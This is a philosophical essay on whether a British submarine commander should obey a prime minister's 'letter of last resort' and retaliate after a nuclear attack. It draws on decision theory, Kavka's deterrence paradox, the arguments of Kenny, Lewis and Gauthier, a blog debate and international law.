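The philosopher William MacAskill objected to functional decision theory in 2019 with a case that resembles the commander's. You must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that you can see, and the right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and she is wrong about once in a trillion trillion cases. The theory implies that you should take the left box and die, because people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb inside. MacAskill thought this plainly wrong. A defender can answer, correctly, that followers of the theory save $100 practically every time, but this does little to help someone who already sees the bomb.

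In the submarine's case, it is not clear that a rule of retaliation is a good one even before an attack. Suppose that a rule of holding fire leaves a 1% chance of an attack that kills 60 million people, so expected deaths are 600,000. Under a rule of retaliation each attack leads to 90 million deaths, so the rule reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of an attack below about 0.67% (600,000 divided by 90 million). Cutting the chance to 0.5% would reduce expected deaths by 150,000, while cutting it to 0.8% would increase them by 120,000. If the enemy cannot detect the order, the chance stays at 1% and the order adds 300,000 expected deaths.

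The result depends on the proportions, not on the 1%. Retaliation increases the death toll of an attack by half, so a policy of retaliating has to reduce the risk of attack by more than a third to save lives overall. The traveller's rule was worth following if it improved his chances of survival by one in 1,000.

Whether an order to retaliate saves lives depends on how likely the enemy is to learn of it. Suppose that an enemy who learned of the order would never attack, and that otherwise the chance of an attack is 1%. The order would then save lives on balance only if the enemy had a better than one-in-three chance of learning of it, which seems unlikely when the letter is kept in a safe within a safe. The threshold drops to about one in 200 if, as in the previous section's example, an enemy who learned of an order to *hold fire* would certainly attack.

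Prime ministers may be fairly translucent because of their public records. Translucent is Gauthier's term for people whose intentions others can detect more often than chance, but not always. Submarine commanders are not public figures, so an enemy can hardly predict what a particular one will do, and can at best predict how British crews in general would behave. A commander who reasons about policy therefore has to ask what rule British crews follow and whether the enemy had any idea of it.

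### Why did the enemy attack?

A rational enemy that could read British intentions perfectly, and had more to lose than to gain from a nuclear exchange, would never attack if Britain was going to retaliate. So if a commander opens the letter and finds an order to fire, something has gone wrong, and the case for obeying the order depends partly on what went wrong.

The enemy may have wrongly expected the submarine to hold fire. If the rule of retaliation was worth having before the attack, policy evaluation still favours firing, because a rule that usually deters will sometimes fail when an enemy misjudges the response. Gauthier's 1984 theory also favours firing. As MacIntosh explains it, someone following that theory holds fire only on learning that the threat could never have made an attack less likely.

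But the attack is itself evidence that the order had no effect. Suppose a prime minister thought the order was equally likely to cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.2% or to leave it unchanged. The average is 0.6%, just low enough to justify the order. An attack is five times as likely if the order had no effect, so when one comes the commander should be about 83% sure that the threat never did any good. Strict policy evaluation still favours firing, since the prime minister allowed for this possibility beforehand. This is hard to accept, because the commander would be killing 30 million people for a rule that had probably never protected anyone.

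An enemy may also understand the threat and ignore it. Parfit thought that if nobody could hide their intentions, most people would do best to keep their promises and ignore threats. Gauthier likewise suggested that the rational response to someone who makes threats may be a policy of resisting them. Threatening such an enemy does not reduce the risk of attack, so a rule of retaliating against that enemy only adds deaths. A prime minister might still want a rule that covers every possible enemy, because some can be deterred and the commander may not know which one attacked.

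The case for firing is weakest after an accident, such as a launch on a false alarm, because a threat of retaliation can do little to prevent a mistake. Suppose that accidents account for 0.4 points of the 1% risk. To bring the total below 0.67%, an order to retaliate would have to cut the chance of a deliberate attack by more than half, from 0.6% to under 0.27%. If accidents made up over two-thirds of the risk, an order to retaliate after any attack could not save lives in expectation even if it deterred every deliberate one. An order to fire only after a deliberate attack would be better, but an enemy might then try to pass off an attack as an accident. The commander, who might know little beyond what the radio picks up, might be unable to tell the difference and would then have to fire after both or neither.

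## Would it be right to fire?

James Callaghan and Denis Healey both held posts in which they might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Callaghan indicated that he would have done so, while Healey said that he would not. Both men's views featured in *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC documentary.

Callaghan said that the weapons had value only as a deterrent, so if using them ever became necessary, the deterrent had failed. But if he had reached that point and felt it necessary, "then I would have done it". The New Statesman also quotes him as saying that if he had lived after pressing the button, "I could never, ever have forgiven myself". Farley (2008), an American academic who recommended the programme, took him to mean that he would have retaliated even if Britain had already been destroyed. Callaghan's quoted words are narrower, since he was imagining himself alive with a button to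 press, not describing his letters. He also did not explain what would make firing necessary once the deterrent had failed.

Healey, defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, was one of the people who would have decided in Harold Wilson's place. In Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, he says he would not have fired because most of the dead would be innocent civilians. According to Harrowell, who blogged about the broadcast, Healey repeatedly pretended to authorise the bombers during exercises in the High Wycombe bunker, having already decided not to launch a real attack. Farley adds that he had to keep this secret to keep his job. Healey is the only known British decision-maker who was bluffing, though he never wrote a letter because he was never prime minister.

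David Greig's play *The Letter of Last Resort* (2012) makes both choices look absurd. On her first day, a new prime minister tries to write to a submarine commander. An order to retaliate would kill people after the deterrent had failed, and ThreeWeeks' *The Letter Of Last Resort And Good With People* (2012) puts the number at twenty million. An order to hold fire would make Trident pointless, according to Time Out's *The Bomb*. "The only rational way to behave is to be irrational," her adviser tells her. The objection to holding fire is weaker than it sounds, because the order undermines Trident only if the enemy learns of it or guesses it. Philosophers have focused on the objection to retaliating.

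### Kavka's paradox

Healey could bluff, but Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked what a good person should do when bluffing would not work. He defined a "special deterrent situation", in which a defender correctly believes four things.

1. Only a sincere intention to retaliate, in a way that harms innocent people, is likely to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
2. That intention would very likely succeed.
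3. The attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the attack, or less.
4. If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Most people also accept what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do something you know to be wrong. If a man plans a murder and his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional does not seem to excuse it. Someone who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is not much better if the neighbour never insults him.

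The principle implies that the defender must not form the intention. But the intention will probably save millions of people and harm nobody, and the risk that the defender will act on it is small. Kavka thought that with so much at stake, even someone who believes that killing the innocent is always wrong could accept that risk. So it is right to form the intention but wrong to carry it out, and the principle is false. In his view it fails because whether an intention is right doesn't depend only on the intended act. An intention to retaliate also affects what other people do, and if it deters them from attacking, the retaliation never happens.

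A second difficulty is that good and rational people cannot simply decide to have this intention, as in the toxin puzzle. They would first have to corrupt themselves, perhaps through re-education that left them caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compared a person who refuses to try this, one who succeeds, and one who sincerely tries but fails. He suspected that we admire the last person most.

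The letters probably do not meet Kavka's first condition. He expected real cases to be rare because bluffing is usually promising, and an order that nobody reads is about as good a bluff as a state could devise. Bluffing with a whole crew is harder, because its members train for years to fire and would all have to keep the secret. The paradox therefore applies more to the crew's readiness to fire than to what the prime minister writes.

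### Three answers

| | Intending to retaliate | Retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenny | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Right | Right |
| Kavka and Lewis | Right | Wrong |

Gauthier was writing about rationality, and Kenny and Kavka mostly about morality. Lewis thought the difference unimportant here because, if your aims are good and urgent enough, pursuing them irrationally is also morally wrong.

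Anthony Kenny defended the Wrongful Intentions Principle in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). He accepted that a condition can sometimes make an intention innocent. It is all right to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, because imprisoning him would then be legitimate. But Kenny held that massacring civilians is never legitimate, so intending to do it is wrong even with the condition "if they attack us".

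He also considered an argument like Kavka's, which a journalist at *The Times* attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes. If only an immoral intention can prevent a catastrophe that you have a duty to prevent, is the intention really immoral? Bishop B. C. Butler replied that you cannot intend to respond to something you are certain will never happen, and that nobody can be certain deterrence will always work. Kenny called this reply decisive, but it proves only that the intention is real. Hughes could agree and still say that the intention was justified.

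Kenny's better argument is about the people in the chain of command. He conceded that political leaders might deter an enemy without intending to fire, since an enemy fears what the weapons could do. But a country can use the weapons only if its servicemen are willing to fire them, and Kenny, who respected the military profession, was appalled that a good serviceman had to be ready to commit murder on a gigantic scale. A prime minister who writes "do not retaliate" does not remove this objection, because the envelope is sealed and the crew sails ready to obey either order.

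Kenny asked defenders of deterrence what they thought they should do if it failed. He regarded a friend who would surrender as morally on his side, and could then discuss risks and costs with him. A friend who would fire had, in Kenny's view, "murder in his heart". Healey would have passed this test, but Callaghan probably would not have.

Lewis saw no contradiction in approving of the intention to retaliate and condemning the act, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different things. Someone who forms the intention and stands ready to act on it protects the country and is also prepared to massacre people. Lewis thought only God at the Last Judgement would need to judge both in a single verdict. He had some sympathy for vengefulness, which he thought inseparable from love of one's country. But revenge on the Soviet Union would have fallen mostly on people who obeyed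 their rulers out of fear.

This gives a commander who has opened the letter a clear answer, which is to hold fire. It is less useful beforehand, because commanders who already accept that answer do not intend to fire, and so lack the intention that was supposed to protect everyone. The two verdicts therefore work better for judging other people than as a plan.

Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part I*, imagined that you are in a maze full of lethal traps while a benevolent expert gives you directions through headphones. You will survive only if you obey without thinking. Training yourself to do that would dispose you to shoot an innocent person on command, but you are morally certain that the expert will never give such a command. Pruss concluded that it can be permissible to acquire a disposition to do wrong in circumstances that you are morally certain will not arise. He was not sure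 whether it would still be permissible if there were a 10% chance that the expert was not so benevolent. Prime ministers face similar uncertainty. They write the letter because deterrence might fail, so they cannot excuse an order to retaliate by saying that nobody will ever have to obey it.

### Could anyone know that only revenge was left?

After solving the paradox, Lewis said that it had nothing to do with real nuclear weapons. He compared it to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in return for yours. In his view, a Christian should not agonise over whether someone who accepts is a hero or a damned soul, because the Devil cannot save anyone. Lewis thought it just as preposterous to imagine a retaliator who knows that retaliation would achieve nothing but revenge.

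1. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. He would not know how powerful they were, which way the wind was blowing or how many people would survive the months ahead. He could not tell whether he still had a country to protect.
2. A counterattack might therefore be useless, or it might do some good by destroying weapons the enemy had not fired, by stopping the war, or by preventing the enemy from dominating what was left of the world. It might also provoke another attack, and surrender might be better.
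3. Retaliators should intend to fire only if firing is the best gamble on what they know, and only as much as that justifies.
4. This threat deters well enough. Even a strike on missile bases would kill huge numbers of people, and the enemy could not be sure that an angry survivor would stop there.
5. An intention to take useless revenge is therefore an unnecessary danger, and it is wrong to form it. The paradox disappears because the intention and the act are both wrong.

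Kenny and Kavka objected that the limited threat still needs a threat of all-out revenge behind it to stop the enemy from escalating. Lewis replied that nobody under an all-out attack could recognise it as one, and that even then, a counterattack launched in the hope of doing some good would be enough of a threat. America did have plans for massive strikes, but he pointed out that having a plan does not mean intending to carry it out.

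In *Tony Blair talks about life as "a Trot"*, Rampen (2017) reports that Blair told Peter Hennessy that any leader facing a nuclear war would struggle to tell which course was right.

The rest of the argument fits the letters less well. Lewis was writing about a large American arsenal and a commander-in-chief who was still alive. He thought crews would be right to obey an order to fire, partly because whoever gave it would probably know more than they did. A prime minister writes a letter of last resort before the attack, perhaps years before, and so knows nothing about it.

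A British submarine could also do less good by firing. Forty warheads could not disarm Russia. A limited strike meant to stop the war would work only if somebody could negotiate afterwards, and the submarine cannot safely transmit any demands. A smaller threat also has to be more believable to deter an attack. If the attacker in the earlier game would lose 40 points instead of 90 from a strike confined to useful targets, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 20% instead of 10%.

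### What would firing achieve?

The most plausible useful purpose of firing is to protect British survivors. This came up between 19 July and 25 August 2026, when readers of the blog Naval Gazing argued about the letters. Its author, who signs as bean, argued for holding fire but said he would probably write "retaliate" himself, for game-theory reasons.

| View | Argument | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the commitment | Basil Marte: spite is how this bit of game theory feels from the inside. It makes the present outcome worse but gets you better treatment later. | bean: the order is secret, so the enemy would have to bet its country on a guess about it. |
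| Spare lives | Hugh Fisher: a few British warheads would achieve nothing and leave everyone worse off. | Onux: it cannot be moral to leave an evil state free to do the same to others. |
| Protect survivors | Onux: most of the population might still be alive and defenceless against an invasion. | bean: the commander would then hear them on the radio and could find out what they wanted. |

Marte's argument depends on a later round, which a destroyed state does not have. Firing might make future aggressors fear other countries' submarines, but that is a weak reason to kill millions of people.

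Onux has the better case, because radio silence is evidence about the government and its transmitters, not about the population. In his scenario, a handful of warheads hit Downing Street, Northwood and a few other places, and a dozen or so more destroy the main air and naval bases. Nobody with authority over the submarine survives, but most of the country is alive. Bean answered that the letters are not meant for this situation. But Onux pointed out that most modern radio does not carry far and that the power might be out everywhere. Even if the commander heard somebody claiming to be the new prime minister, it might be the enemy.

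Bean agreed only that he would fire, whatever the letter said, if he were the commander and knew that Russia had destroyed Britain's forces and was preparing to invade. Lewis's argument supports him only if firing would probably help. A strike might stop an invasion, or it might provoke a second attack on the people it was meant to save. Kenny insisted that a government shares the blame for deaths on its own side if it could foresee that its attack would provoke them. If more people have survived, a launch could save more lives, but it could also lead to more deaths.

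### The four orders

An unqualified order to retaliate requires the commander to fire even when no good can come of it, which Lewis thought wicked. An unqualified order to hold fire is also flawed, because it forbids even a launch that would save people. But wrongly holding fire is easier to correct than wrongly firing, since a commander who holds fire today can still fire next week after learning something new, whereas nobody can recall a missile. Onux worried that delay would give the enemy time to find and sink the submarine. Bean thought the danger small, since the Soviet navy never had much success tracking missile submarines.

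Lewis's reason for obeying orders applies best to the option of joining an ally. A surviving American or Australian government would know more than the commander and could fit any strike into a wider plan, or keep the missiles out of a war that was ending. But it might also want to use the missiles for something no British government would have approved. A foreign leader would then have to answer the moral question of whether to fire.

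"Use your own judgement" is the only one of the four orders that lets the commander follow Lewis's rule and fire only if doing so is likely to do some good. The commander at least knows that an attack has happened. But this order leaves one person, probably grieving and short of information, to decide whether millions of people live.

### Who attacked?

A reader, Bernd, pointed out that the system works only if the crew already knows whom to retaliate against. Bean replied that only Russia could plausibly hit Britain hard enough to leave no successor government, and he doubted that even Russia could today. After a smaller attack, someone would be left to identify the right target.

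This inference is sound only if it takes a huge attack to silence the government. If Onux is right that fewer than twenty warheads might do it, the silence does not show that Russia attacked, because a much smaller nuclear power could have caused it. Survivors might know who was responsible but be unable to tell the submarine. A commander who fired at the usual target could then kill millions of people in a country that had no part in the attack, and perhaps bring it into the war against whoever was left. No theory in the table above justifies that, and waiting is the only obvious way to reduce the risk.

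### The law

On the day of the BBC broadcast, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) called the discussion monstrous and cited the International Court of Justice. The court's 1996 advisory opinion held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. But the court could not decide whether this applied in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing both statements, and the president's casting vote carried it.

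The self-defence exception applies more easily while the government still exists. Self-defence requires someone or something to defend, so a commander could appeal to it if there were survivors or allies to protect, but hardly if Britain was gone.

The other possible defence is reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The judges said only that any reprisal would have to be proportionate. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilians, but Britain maintains that the protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. It also reserved a right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians in kind, but only if the sole purpose is to make the enemy stop, the enemy has ignored a formal warning, and the decision comes from the highest level of government. A prime minister's letter might just satisfy the last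 condition. But the commander could hardly deliver the warning, and if the attack was already over, firing could not serve the purpose of stopping it.
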